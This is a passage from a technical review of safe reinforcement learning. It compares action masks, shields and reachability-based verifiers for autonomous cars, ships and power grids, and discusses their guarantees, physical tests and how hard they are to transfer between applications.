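As the theory predicts, PPO did badly when it learned from executed actions. The penalty made the largest difference with the fixed fallback, where it nearly eliminated interventions. The mask did better than a fixed fallback without a penalty, which agrees with the traffic-signal study in Lemgo. Small gaps in the table mean little, because the standard deviation was at least 0.09 in every row except the third.

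The overall average is a poor guide to discrete masks, because three of the five variants used the simple continuous mask, which needs a box-shaped safe set. The ranking also depended on the algorithm: with the deep Q-network, random replacement again beat the mask (−0.05 against −0.15), but with one of the continuous algorithms the mask ranked first.

### Why traffic may give a different answer

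In both benchmark tasks, the goal state, an upright pendulum or a hovering drone, is well inside the safe region, so an agent that masters the task rarely needs its shield. A car crossing a junction, however, has to drive through places where other cars could hit it, so its verifier may keep rejecting its actions however well it drives.

A random replacement action is also less disruptive for a drone than for a car. A random drone command lasts a fraction of a second and the next command can correct it, whereas a random lane change, even an approved one, may make a car miss its exit. The drone benchmark has no other drivers, and its disturbances stay within known limits.

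Krasowski and colleagues think their results are likely to apply to more complicated systems, because engineers often reduce such systems to a simple model plus a disturbance. That simplification is reasonable for lane keeping, but less so for negotiating with other drivers. Krasowski and colleagues also call for comparisons on more complex tasks before anyone draws firm conclusions.

### Fewer useless trials

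The best evidence that masks speed up learning comes from games in which most actions are impossible. Huang and Ontañón trained PPO agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game. The agent first has to select a unit to command, and usually only two squares on the map contain one it can use. Larger maps therefore make a random choice much less likely to work. The alternative to the mask was a penalty for invalid actions, which the researchers tried at four strengths, including zero:

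| Map | Chance of selecting a usable unit at random | Best average score with a penalty | Average score with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 0.5 | 40 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 1 | 40 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 0.5 | 40 |

The masked agents found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map. Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and the strongest penalty failed even there, apparently because it discouraged the agent from exploring.

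Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identify a second reason. An unmasked agent can unlearn an action before it reaches a place where the action is useful. For example, a car might have a "take the exit" action that does nothing except at an exit. Every useless attempt lowers the action's score. Because the network uses the same weights for all states, the score also falls at exits the car has never visited.

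They prove that the action's probability at such an unvisited state is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K grows with every update. With 43 actions, the probability starts at about 0.023 and falls to 0.0001 by the time K reaches 5.4. In the game Craftax, the measured probability of descending a staircase fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million, which the mask prevented. The final returns were similar, 45.6 with the mask and 43.9 without it, so the mask mainly saved time.

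Masks can also matter when an agent has only a few chances to act. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to limit a site's peak electricity load. The agent could switch equipment off only a limited number of times, and it never learned to manage the load without a mask based on human knowledge.

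### When the mask removes good actions

These results don't transfer directly to safety masks, because an invalid move in a game achieves nothing. The proof by Zabounidis and colleagues assumes that every invalid action is worse than some valid one. This assumption fails whenever a cautious traffic verifier rejects a harmless action that would have been the best choice.

Stappert and colleagues describe a mask that makes the same trade-off explicit. It allows only actions within a distance M of the one a rule of thumb suggests. If the rule suggests ordering 100 items and M is 20, the agent can order between 80 and 120. The agent avoids many bad orders, but if the best order is 150, it can never learn to place it. In their experiments, such masks often improved the policy considerably, but overly restrictive ones made it worse.

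In Aachen, the lane check mostly helped the agent reach its goal, while the cautious intersection check hindered it. The benefit of a mask therefore depends on which actions it removes, and a verifier that rejects fewer safe actions should make learning easier.

### The same limit expressed in two ways

Delavari and colleagues compared several ways of reducing a car's actions in the CARLA simulator. The aim was faster training and smoother driving, so no verifier checked for collisions. Each action combines a steering value with one of two throttle settings. These are the four most informative versions:

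- **Full:** 11 steering values from −0.5 to 0.5, or 22 actions in total.
- **Fixed:** only the five steering values from −0.2 to 0.2.
- **Masked:** all 22 actions, but the mask removes any that would change the steering by more than 0.2 in one step.
- **Relative:** the agent chooses a change in steering of between −0.2 and 0.2, which gives 10 actions.

The second column shows how many steps each agent needed to reach 60% of the best reward that any agent achieved. The others show how often it completed the test routes:

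| Version | Training steps | One turn | Several turns | Straight | Full training route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 1.02 million | 70% | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Fixed | 1.41 million | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Full | 1.88 million | 75% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Masked | 2.75 million | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The masked agent was the slowest to train, although Delavari and colleagues expected the mask to speed up training. The limit on steering can't be the whole reason, because the relative agent has practically the same limit and was the fastest. The way the actions are expressed is a more likely reason. "Steer a little further left" means the same thing in every state, so the relative agent can apply what it learns everywhere. The masked agent has to learn about 22 separate actions, more than half of which are unavailable at any moment.

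The success rates are less reliable than the training times. The agent was tested on only four one-turn routes, five times each, and always took its most probable action, so its runs on each route were probably similar. The 25% success rate may just mean that it completed one of the four routes.

Restricting the car too much also harmed learning. Two other versions with only three fixed steering values earned less reward in training, probably because the car had too little room to manoeuvre.

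### Three manoeuvres or continuous control

A short list of actions can limit an agent even before a mask removes any. *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) replaces the three regular manoeuvres of the 2020 lane-changing agent with continuous steering and acceleration, and uses projection to keep them safe. In one version, the agent also receives a penalty proportional to the size of the correction.

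Wang tested the agents on recorded motorway traffic from highD and in SUMO, a simulator in which other vehicles react. None of the protected agents collided while their protection was on:

| Agent | Reached the goal, recorded traffic | Reached the goal, reactive traffic | Collided without protection, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 83.4% | 88.0% | 3.1% |
| Projection | 93.2% | 68.8% | 29.3% |
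| Projection with penalty | 88.1% | 82.4% | 4.3% |
| Masked, from 2020 | 85.7% | – | 23% |

On recorded traffic, the continuous agent reached its goal 7.5 percentage points more often than the masked one. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that the coarse set of three actions could explain this. But the two agents may not have faced the same test. The 23% collision rate matches that in the 2020 study, so Wang probably took the figures from there, and the scenarios in that study lasted about 12 seconds instead of 40.

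In reactive traffic, projection without a penalty lowered the agent's goal-reaching rate by 19 percentage points. The protected agent reached its goal as often as the unprotected one only in recorded traffic, although the paper's abstract omits that limit. Adding the penalty recovered most of the loss in reactive traffic but lowered the rate in recorded traffic by five points.

### What a protected agent doesn't learn

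The last column of Wang's results shows the clearest harm. Without its shield, the agent trained with plain projection collided more than nine times as often as one that had never had a shield. The penalty almost eliminated this difference, because it made the agent learn which commands the shield would correct.

Agents trained with a mask in games also depend on it, to varying degrees. Huang and Ontañón's agents still scored between 17 and 34 points out of 40 without it. In Craftax, removing the mask reduced the return from 45.6 to −0.9. Conversely, the ship agents trained without a mask performed poorly when given one.

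Zabounidis and colleagues reduce the agent's dependence on the mask by training the network to predict which actions the mask will allow. With the real mask in place, this extra training raised the Craftax agent's return from 45.6 to 48.8. When the predictions replaced the real mask, the return was 43.2. The predictions were 99% accurate, which is enough for a game, but a car would still need a verifier because one wrong approval in a hundred could be fatal.

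This dependence can matter even for a car that normally uses an action mask, because Fulton and Platzer's 2018 method lifts the mask when the environment no longer matches the model.

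## What do the guarantees rest on, and have they been tested outside simulation?

A hard guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and each of the main assumptions can fail in ordinary use. Recorded data can show that an assumption is false but can't prove that it will always hold. There is also little evidence from physical tests. In the most closely documented trial, a shielded model car avoided an obstacle at no more than 0.5 m/s, about a third of walking pace.

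### The premises and how they fail

According to Krasowski and colleagues, a hard guarantee needs a starting state that the verifier can prove safe, a model that covers all behaviour relevant to safety, and measurements with a known maximum error. In traffic, other road users must also stay inside the predicted region, the check must finish in time, and a fail-safe action must always exist.

A software update can be enough to make the model wrong. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, modelled a car's brakes on a test bench. Their predicted region contained the measurements from all eight test runs. When they doubled one setting in the pressure controller, the pressure rose faster than the model allowed and left the predicted region between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the run.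 This error might have been harmless, since faster brakes shorten the stopping distance. But an update that slowed the brakes would have been dangerous, because the verifier would have kept using stopping distances that were too short.

Sensor errors can exceed the assumed limits. Wang and Althoff (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, allow for errors of 0.1 metres in the car's own position and 0.1 m/s in its speed. If the car measures its speed as 20 m/s and follows another car travelling at exactly 20 m/s, then with the paper's reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking limit of 11.5 m/s², it needs a gap of 6 metres, or 6.3 metres allowing for these errors. But if its true speed is 21 m/s, it needs 8.1 metres, and the verifier would approve a 7-metre gap even though it is too short.

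Such a margin doesn't help if the sensors miss an object. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the agent out of states marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the camera software mistakes a white lorry for sky, the verifier checks every action as if the road were empty.

Other drivers can leave the predicted region. Wang and Althoff show a recorded motorway scene in which a car changed lane and was outside an older method's prediction one second later, because that method considered only braking within the lane. Their set-based prediction includes the lane change but excludes illegal manoeuvres, such as cutting in without leaving a safe distance.

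The safety check can also take too long. Wang and Althoff's car makes a new plan every 0.4 seconds, but the check took 0.473 seconds on average, even on a server, although their abstract describes the guarantees as real-time. A simulation can be paused until the check finishes, but a real car travelling at 30 m/s would cover 14 metres in that time. They expect to shorten the calculation by removing the slower Python parts of the program.

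*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) describes how to account for the delay by reserving a fixed time for the calculation, predicting every state the car could be in when that time is up, and checking actions from those states. If the calculation overruns, the car continues with its last safe plan or starts a fail-safe manoeuvre. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) presents an algorithm that can run in real time on embedded processors, so timing is probably the easiest of these premises to satisfy.

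Finally, a fail-safe action may not exist. Wang and Althoff prepared 2,816 scenarios from motorway recordings, and in 464 of them (16.48%) their program found no safe plan for the car's speed and position along the road at the start. Many of the human drivers were probably following too closely. The researchers removed these scenarios before training, but a driver on a real motorway might switch the system on in such a situation.

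If the program later fails to find a new plan, the car follows the previous plan to its end and then switches to an emergency controller, which brakes or accelerates fully. This reaction is reasonable, but it isn't fail-safe because the program hasn't verified it in advance.

### Checking a model against recordings

Engineers test the premise about the model by conformance checking, which means recording the real system and testing whether its behaviour falls inside what the model allows. A test case consists of a starting state and a sequence of commands. The model conforms to the system if

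Yₖ(real system) ⊆ Yₖ(model) for every time step k and every possible test case.

Here Yₖ is the set of all outputs, such as positions or speeds, that can occur at step k. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) explains that this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety results from the model to the real system. If the model can't reach a collision, a car that conforms to it can't either. But nobody can compute a real car's full set of outputs, so engineers use measurements instead.

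One method starts with a model that predicts a single outcome and adds disturbances of unknown size. A program then finds the smallest disturbances for which the predicted region contains every measurement. In a hypothetical example, a car is told to brake at 5 m/s² in 20 tests and actually brakes at between 4.7 and 5.2 m/s². The fitted disturbance runs from −0.3 to +0.2 m/s², and the verifier has to use the weakest braking, 4.7 m/s². Even a hundred more measurements in this range wouldn't prove the model correct, because the car might later brake at only 4.4 m/s², for example on wet leaves, which would refute it.

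Data can still show how likely the model is to contain the next run. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, show that if a program fits d disturbance sizes to n independent runs, the expected probability that a new run also falls inside the model is at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

The bound holds because at most d runs determine the fitted sizes, and deleting any other run would leave them unchanged. A new run can fall outside the model fitted to the other n runs only if it is one of the at most d runs that would determine the fit to all n + 1. Each run is equally likely to be among those, so the chance that the new run falls outside the model is at most d/(n + 1).

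For a simulated pendulum with five disturbance sizes and 500 runs, the formula gives 99.0%, averaged over all the data sets the researchers might have collected. For their particular data set, they can guarantee only 95%, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Raising this to 98% would take about 1,160 runs.

These percentages are low for a car that constantly needs new predictions. An hour contains 1,800 two-second periods, so at 99% up to 18 of them could fall outside the model on average. The proof wouldn't cover those periods, though the car wouldn't necessarily crash in them.

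The bound is much weaker for the brakes. The program fitted six disturbance sizes to six runs, so the formula guarantees at most 1 − 6/7, or 14%. The model also contained the two runs left out of the fit, but Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need many more tests.

The new run must also come from the same conditions as the old ones. All eight brake tests started at 100 km/h with the same commanded pressure, so the bound doesn't cover gentle braking. The bound also stopped applying when the team changed the controller. They updated the model with a single new run, which almost tripled the margin for error in the braking torque. The enlarged model was built to contain that run, so the fit is no evidence that it will contain the next one. If engineers have no new data, they can only widen the margins by judgement.

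Conformance at each separate moment is enough to transfer a proof that the car stays out of a dangerous region. Rules about sequences can require a stricter test, called trace conformance, in which the model must be able to reproduce each recorded run as a whole. Suppose a model allows a ship to head north or north-east but never to switch between the two. A real ship that switches passes the moment-by-moment test because the model allows both headings, but a proof that the modelled ship keeps its course does not hold for the real one.

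Wang and Althoff say that a conformance check with data from the real vehicle "should be performed" for their model, but they don't report one, so their guarantee applies to the simulated car.

### How much each driving study can claim

Wang and Althoff list 29 earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning for driving and state what kind of guarantee each provides. Grouped by guarantee, they look like this:

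| Guarantee | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| For unlimited time | 4 | Mirchevska and colleagues, the motorway and Aachen masks |
| For the planned period | 4 | Kochdumper and colleagues |
| For one time step | 2 | Wang's projection method |
| With a certain probability | 3 | Isele and colleagues, Bouton and colleagues (two studies) |
| If the model is accurate, or for simplified dynamics | 2 | Fulton and Platzer (2018) |
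| None | 14 | Zhang, Kacem and colleagues |

All four studies in the first row use action masks. Wang and Althoff present their method as the first to offer an unlimited hard guarantee for an agent with continuous actions.

A guarantee that covers only the planned period can be very short. In the driving tests by Kochdumper and colleagues, the plan covers 0.8 seconds, after which the car could be in a state with no safe action, as in the example of the car approaching the wall. They suggest adding a fail-safe planner or requiring every plan to end in a safe state. Malik's shield for power grids also checks one step ahead, and its results showed that a one-step check may achieve little.

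A mask or shield does not by itself prove that an agent is safe. Of the 14 studies without a guarantee, eight restrict or correct actions, but they rely on assumptions that can fail, such as a fixed safety gap or other cars driving at constant speed. Zhang, Kacem and colleagues' check assumes that braking is always safe at an intersection, which isn't true if the car stops in the path of crossing traffic. The other six studies rely on the reward or on making the agent avoid risk.

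The categories are also less distinct than they look. Wang and Althoff name an accurate model as a condition only for Fulton and Platzer's method, but every hard guarantee in the table needs one. The "unlimited time" guarantees cover only collisions that are the agent's fault, so the car can still be in other collisions.

### What recorded traffic can't show

In tests on recorded traffic, the agent takes one vehicle's place and the others repeat their original movements, whatever it does. Wang and Althoff tried their safety check on such recordings with a car that chose its actions at random:

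| Outcome | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| No safe plan at the start | 17.61% |
| Collision caused by another vehicle | 11.51% |
| Reached the goal | 23.79% |
| Ran out of time | 47.09% |

The car caused no collisions, which a sound verifier should ensure even for random actions. But another vehicle hit it in 14% of the scenarios that had a safe plan at the start. Many of these collisions are probably artefacts of using recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the car. If the car slows down where the original driver kept going, the recorded vehicle behind drives into it, although a real driver would usually have braked.

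A recording can't show which of these collisions would have happened on a real road. A car that brakes for no reason on a busy motorway risks being hit. Researchers hide this danger if they leave out all collisions caused by others and exaggerate it if they count them all, so they also need to test the agent in traffic that reacts to it.

Recordings also make the task easier in some ways. The other drivers left room for the vehicle that the agent replaces, so there is always at least one route without a collision, even if the verifier can't prove it safe in advance. The recorded drivers also don't react to the agent, for example by closing a gap when it signals or overtaking when it is slow. Wang's projection agent reached far fewer of its goals in simulated traffic that reacted to it.

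### Physical tests

Kochdumper and colleagues tested their shield on an F1tenth car, a racing car about half a metre long. They recorded the real car's movements and used conformance checking to set the limits on disturbances and measurement errors. The measured errors reached about 6 centimetres in position and 0.09 m/s in speed. They then trained an agent, without the shield, on four maps similar to the test course.

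On the real course, the car located itself and detected obstacles with a laser scanner. The shield computed every state the car could reach in the next two seconds and changed the agent's speed and steering commands as little as possible to keep the car clear of obstacles. The agent reached the goal with the shield but drove into an obstacle without it.

This is a success because the shield worked with noisy sensors and a small on-board computer, and its limits came from measurements of the car itself. But the test was easy in other respects. Correcting a command took 0.14 seconds on average. The model car moved at most 7 centimetres in that time, while a car at 30 m/s would cover more than 4 metres. The paper describes no other traffic on the course and gives no success rate over repeated runs. The shield also used projection for continuous commands, so the test provides little evidence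 about masks for discrete actions.

In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, a version of the same shield prevented all ten collisions that the agent had caused or suffered without it. The share of goals reached rose from 95.35% to 96.25%. The agent had again trained without the shield, so adding this kind of protection only after training doesn't always make an agent less successful.

Masks and shields have also run on real equipment outside road traffic, in Cui and colleagues' trial on a 17-ton vessel and in the home energy system in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*. But the vessel's mask contained no right-of-way rules, and a home energy system is much simpler than a public grid.

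Mirchevska, Bouton, Yan and their colleagues all tested their masked driving agents in simulation. Delavari and colleagues observed in 2025 that most studies of masking and similar methods use simulators unrelated to driving, or apply fixed masks that ignore the car's current state. In November 2025, Könighofer and colleagues still described shielded agents in robotics and autonomous driving as the first steps towards real-world use.

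Researchers have tested parts of the verification software in full-size cars, but not with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Koschi's drives near Munich tested the prediction of other road users. Wang and Althoff mention real test drives with the vehicle model they use, from Pek and Althoff's work on a conventional fail-safe planner. These drives show that the software can work on the road, but they aren't evidence for masked agents, because a learning agent can find and exploit small errors in a verifier, as Ceusters and colleagues found in their energy system. A hand-written planner doesn't learn to do this.

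## Why can a verifier built for one application rarely be used in another?

A verifier built for one application rarely works in another because its rules, its fail-safe action and the shortcuts that make it fast depend on facts about one kind of traffic or machine. In their 2024 ship study, Krasowski and Althoff remark that researchers usually tailor action verification to one application, so it can't be transferred directly. They make this remark while reviewing earlier work and don't test it. But their research group has built verifiers for motorways (2020), city junctions (2022) and the open sea (2024), and comparing the three provides a test. The group reused several parts from one verifier to the next with new numbers, but never reused a whole verifier.

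### The parts of a verifier

The table splits the group's three verifiers into six parts and adds Malik's shield for power grids, as its appendix describes it:

| Part | Motorway (2020) | City (2022) | Open sea (2024) | Power grid (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Car, braking at up to 11.5 m/s² | Car, braking at up to 8 m/s² | Ship, accelerating at up to 0.24 m/s² | Power flow on every line |
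| Prediction of others | Every position they could reach | The same, plus conflict zones | Constant course, with reachable positions only for emergencies | One simulated outcome |
| Rules | Safe distance | Safe distance, speed limit, permitted turns | Collision rules for two ships | Line loading of at most 0.98 |
| Fail-safe action | Safe cruise controller | Brake, or leave the junction and then brake | Emergency controller | Do nothing |
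| Action list | 4 actions | 64 actions | 49 actions | Do nothing or disconnect one line |
| Shortcut | Checks one ending, full braking | Checks two endings | Assumes the other ship holds its course | Looks one step ahead |

The dynamics model and the prediction are the easiest parts of a verifier to reuse, because the same equations often work with new limits. With an acceleration limit of 8 m/s², a car can be 4 metres from its expected position after one second. With the 0.045 m/s² assumed for other ships, the same formula puts a ship 4 metres off after 13 seconds. Only the acceleration limit changes in the code, but finding its value requires measurements of real ships.

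A proof can also leave numbers such as the braking rate open. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove a braking rule safe for a train whose response to its controls isn't known exactly. The shield starts with a cautious estimate of the braking rate and raises it as measurements come in. At 20 m/s, a train needs 250 metres to stop if its brakes are guaranteed to deliver at least 0.8 m/s², but only 200 metres if the guaranteed rate is 1 m/s². The same proof covers both cases, but changing the braking rate doesn't make it apply to a ship that has to turn, and an expert still has to write the model.

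Rules and fail-safe actions are harder to reuse. If they don't fit the new application, the verifier may approve dangerous actions or reject so many harmless ones that the agent can't make progress.

### From the motorway to the city

Moving from motorway to city driving was the smaller change, and the city version kept much of the motorway verifier. Krasowski and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of their motorway study. Both versions use the same trajectory planner, the same program for set-based prediction and the idea of invariably safe states, and both discard senseless actions before checking the rest.

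The city agent needed a longer action list than the motorway agent, which chose only between lanes while the planner worked out a suitable speed. The city agent also chooses a direction and an acceleration, which gives it 63 regular actions. The researchers note that more values would cover more complex junctions. A fourth direction, for example, would raise the total to 84.

The fail-safe action changed because braking isn't always safe at a junction. Suppose a car is crossing at 5 m/s and has 9 metres to go before its rear leaves the junction. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 1.6 metres, in the path of crossing traffic. If it accelerates at 8 m/s², it clears the junction in one second, but by then it is travelling at 13 m/s and needs another 10.6 metres to stop. The verifier therefore also has to check that the road beyond the junction is clear before the car accelerates.

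Even a value of 8 m/s² doesn't transfer well from braking to accelerating, since few cars can accelerate that hard. At 3 m/s², the car in the example would need 1.3 seconds to get out. A verifier that assumed one second could let the car enter when a crossing vehicle was already too close.

Conflict zones were the largest addition. Together with the lane check, they stopped the collisions in Aachen but also kept the agent from reaching most of its goals. The finished verifier still didn't suit every junction in the city, because the fourth site required knowledge of signs and traffic lights.

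### From the road to the sea

Much less of the verifier carried over from road vehicles to ships. Krasowski and Althoff state that set-based prediction can be transferred from road users to ships, and they use it, but mainly to detect emergencies instead of checking every action as it did on the road.

The change makes sense because a manoeuvre to give way may last 200 seconds. In that time, a ship accelerating at 0.045 m/s² could end up 900 metres from its expected position, about five times the length of the agent's ship. A verifier that had to keep clear of this whole region would reject many legal turns. The search for a legal turn instead assumes that the other ship holds its course, and adds a small margin.

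The rest of the verifier was largely new:

- **The rules** concern who gives way and how, and they replace the safe distance. The statechart that tracks which rule applies has no counterpart in the two road verifiers.
- **The manoeuvre search** replaces the trajectory planner. A lane tells a planner where a car should go, but the open sea has no lanes, so the program has to construct a route around the other ship.
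- **The emergency controller** replaces braking. Krasowski and Althoff couldn't define an invariably safe state at sea, because the collision rules don't say what one would be. A ship that stops in another's path is still in its path.

The new verifier has 17 numerical settings, such as the angle that counts as "head-on" and the length of a manoeuvre. The researchers had to tune the settings in the rules by hand.

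Krasowski's dissertation, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), suggests that safe autonomy may arrive at sea earlier than on the road, because ships have far fewer traffic rules and move slowly enough to leave time for computation. Even with these advantages, the group had to rebuild most of the verifier for ships.

### What would be left on a power grid

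A power grid does not even have the quantities that the road and ship verifiers measure, such as distance to other vehicles, position in a lane and stopping distance.

Suppose a power station supplies a town with 90 MW over a direct line and over a detour of two lines through a substation. All three lines are identical, and each can carry 80 MW. The detour has twice the resistance of the direct line, so the direct line carries 60 MW and the detour carries 30 MW. If the agent disconnects the direct line, all 90 MW flow through the detour and immediately load both of its lines to 1.125 times their capacity.

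A car affects the road directly around it, so a traffic verifier can ignore distant vehicles. The city verifier, for example, checks only vehicles within 50 metres. In a power grid, a switch at one end of the network can overload a line at the other, so the verifier has to calculate the flows on the whole network for every action it checks.

A power grid also has no equivalent of braking. A shield can do nothing instead, as Malik's does, but lines can still overload because demand keeps changing. For example, if the town's demand rises to 130 MW with all three lines connected, the direct line carries 87 MW and is overloaded. Shutting down the grid would protect the lines but cause the blackout that the verifier was supposed to prevent.

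The idea of checking every outcome within stated limits could still be used in another application. A grid verifier could compute the line loadings for every demand between, say, 80 and 130 MW, much as set-based prediction covers every acceleration up to a limit. Tabas and Zhang's frequency controller works with regions of safe states, and so does the check on household batteries that Althoff developed with Eichelbeck and Markgraf. But the motorway verifier's code would be of little help in writing either of these systems.

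Moving a verifier between two grids is far easier. Malik's check is the same on both, and the action list adapts automatically, so a grid with 59 lines gives 60 actions. All the differences between the grids are in the simulator. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator, so this transfer is only as easy as building an accurate model of the new grid.

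### Why researchers tailor their verifiers

Tailoring a verifier to one application makes it fast. To approve an action, the verifier must show that the car can stay safe afterwards. Without using knowledge of traffic, it would have to search through the possible continuations. The city agent can choose among 63 regular actions every 0.4 seconds, which gives 63⁵, or almost a billion, possible action sequences over two seconds. The tailored verifier checks only two continuations per action, so it needs at most 126 trajectories.

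This speed matters most in training, when the verifier runs repeatedly. The masked city agents took about 24 hours for 500,000 training steps, or 0.17 seconds per step. If a check had added one second to every step, training would have taken almost a week. Krasowski and colleagues say they limited the verifier to two endings, and left out a more thorough method they already had, because reinforcement learning needs short computation times.

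Tailoring a verifier to one application can also make it reject fewer harmless actions. For example, the prediction program for road traffic assumes that nobody reverses on a motorway. Without this assumption, the program would be valid in more places, such as car parks, but the verifier would reject more harmless actions on the motorway.

In her dissertation, Krasowski describes her methods as conceptually independent of the application, but says that exploiting the properties of each application improved their performance. This is consistent with the remark in the ship study. The concept of predicting a region and masking every action that enters it applies to both cars and ships, but the program that does this quickly enough to be useful relies on lanes, braking or the duties of a stand-on vessel.

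The shortcuts are therefore the main obstacle to transfer. The assumption that full braking keeps the car safe saves a lot of computation on a motorway, but it is sometimes false at a junction and is meaningless for a power grid. Anyone reusing a verifier has to find every such assumption, including those its programmers thought too obvious to write down.

### Moving the scheme or the agent instead

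The general scheme of masking transfers well between applications. The formula for a masked policy depends only on whether each action is allowed, regardless of which program determines this. The ship agent used masking code from the group's earlier survey of provably safe methods. Krasowski points out that designers can also combine the verifier with different learning algorithms, because it sits between the agent and its environment.

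Improvements to the scheme can be equally general. Random replacements and fixed fallbacks ignore which safe action would be best for the task. The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) instead simulates safe continuations and chooses the action with the best predicted outcome. This method isn't specific to cars or ships, but it requires a model of the environment and discrete states. The researchers tested it only in grid worlds, so its value in traffic is unknown.

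The learned policy usually transfers badly. The motorway agent's network takes 16 numbers as input, the city agent's takes 40 and the ship agent's takes 27. The agents also choose from different lists of actions, so none of their networks would fit the other tasks.

A policy can fail in a new place even when the inputs and actions stay the same. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that policies trained to imitate drivers in one city can become unsafe in another, where the road layout, rules and habits differ. Developers usually record human drivers in the new city and train the policy further, which is slow and expensive.

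A sound verifier would keep such a policy safe in the new city but wouldn't make it drive well there. The ship agents that received their mask only after training obeyed every rule but missed more than half of their goals in the constructed encounters, so reusing a verifier may still require retraining the agent.

### The same car in another country

A car verifier is much easier to adapt to another country than to a ship, because the physics stays the same. The traffic rules can also be similar. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether driving programs obey traffic signs, uses Russian traffic rules as its reference and finds that the meaning of its signs overlaps by 92% on average with that in other countries that signed the Vienna Convention. Adapting the benchmark mostly means changing what the signs look like, while the code that checks the rules stays the same.

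This is encouraging, but signs are probably the most standardised part of traffic law. Many other differences concern how drivers should behave, and these fall into two groups, depending on how much of the verifier has to change.

Some differences between applications require only a new number or formula in the verifier. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) discusses a British car whose maker wants to sell it in the United States. Under both countries' rules, drivers should keep a safe distance, but the rules describe that distance differently. Suppose one country required a two-second gap. A car following another at 20 m/s would have to stay 40 metres behind, while the safe-distance formula, with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and equal braking by both cars, requires 8 metres. The verifier would measure the gap the same way in both countries but compare it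 with a different limit.

Other differences require new predictions. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024) gives the example of turning right at a red light, which is allowed in San Francisco but not in New York City. For New York, the mask can remove every action that takes the car past a red light. For San Francisco, it has to allow right turns, but only after checking that the car has stopped and that no pedestrian or crossing car is in the way. Deleting the New York rule without adding these checks would make the verifier unsafe.

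Changing a single number can also break other parts of the verifier. Krasowski and Althoff point out that the settings in their formulas make it easier to adapt to new regulations. But if regulators raised the minimum for a clear turn from 20 to 45 degrees, the search would find no legal turn, because it accepts only turns that reach the minimum within 40 seconds and the agent's fastest turn covers 41 degrees in that time. The ship could still complete a 45-degree turn in 44 seconds.

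Switching rules at a border also requires a complete set of rules for each side. To make this easier, Manas and colleagues suggest a standard for machine-readable traffic rules, similar to the standards for digital maps. If authorities published such rules, developers would no longer each have to interpret the law themselves.

Language models may help find the rules that apply. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that derives the driving requirements for a given traffic situation from the law. It notes that duties can differ even between cities in the same country, for example because of posted speed limits. It also warns that language models easily invent answers when they must pick the relevant provisions from many. For a verifier, an invented permission would be worse than an invented prohibition, so a person should at least check every permission.

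### Comparison, certification and cost

Tailoring verifiers to their applications makes studies hard to compare. The motorway, city and ship agents all caused no collisions, but each faced different traffic, rules and definitions of fault. Their goal-reaching rates can't be used to rank the verifiers' designs, because driving along a motorway is easier than crossing a junction. Krasowski writes that researchers don't yet understand well which methods suit which tasks, or even which are feasible. She recommends publishing the code so that others can run several methods on the same problem.

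Certification also becomes harder. Krasowski expects that autonomous vehicles without legal safety won't be approved for commercial use. An authority that had accepted the motorway verifier could reuse part of its assessment for the city version, such as the evidence for the prediction program, but it would have to examine the conflict zones and the second fail-safe manoeuvre from the beginning. For the ship verifier, it would have to redo almost all of the assessment.

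Every new verifier also takes expert time, because someone has to formalise the rules, measure the limits and tune the settings. The group's three studies don't report how long this took. Later verifiers may take less time as the tools improve, since the city study could already build on the motorway verifier.

Designing a verifier for a single application is arguably ordinary engineering. Engineers don't consider a lift's safety system flawed because it wouldn't work in an aircraft. They reuse mathematics, test methods and components, but design the safety case for each machine. The Aachen results support this view, because that verifier needed more knowledge of its application, such as right of way.

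This reply is convincing for cars, because a manufacturer can spread the cost of one verifier over millions of identical vehicles. It is less convincing for robots that do many different everyday jobs, because a company that builds a few dozen robots for each job can't afford a new research project every time. This is why Krasowski calls for safe methods that generalise across applications.

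## Which general-purpose verification methods exist, and what do they give up?

Shield synthesis, reachability analysis, control barrier functions and the logical proofs that Fulton and Platzer used for cruise control can each produce a verifier for many kinds of machine. Engineers supply a new model and new rules for each application, but the algorithm stays much the same. Shield synthesis produces a verifier that blocks no more than its model requires, but it works only for small discrete models. Set-based reachability analysis can handle more state variables with approximations, which reject some safe actions. Checking a barrier function takes little computation, but finding one is hard.

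### From a rule to a shield

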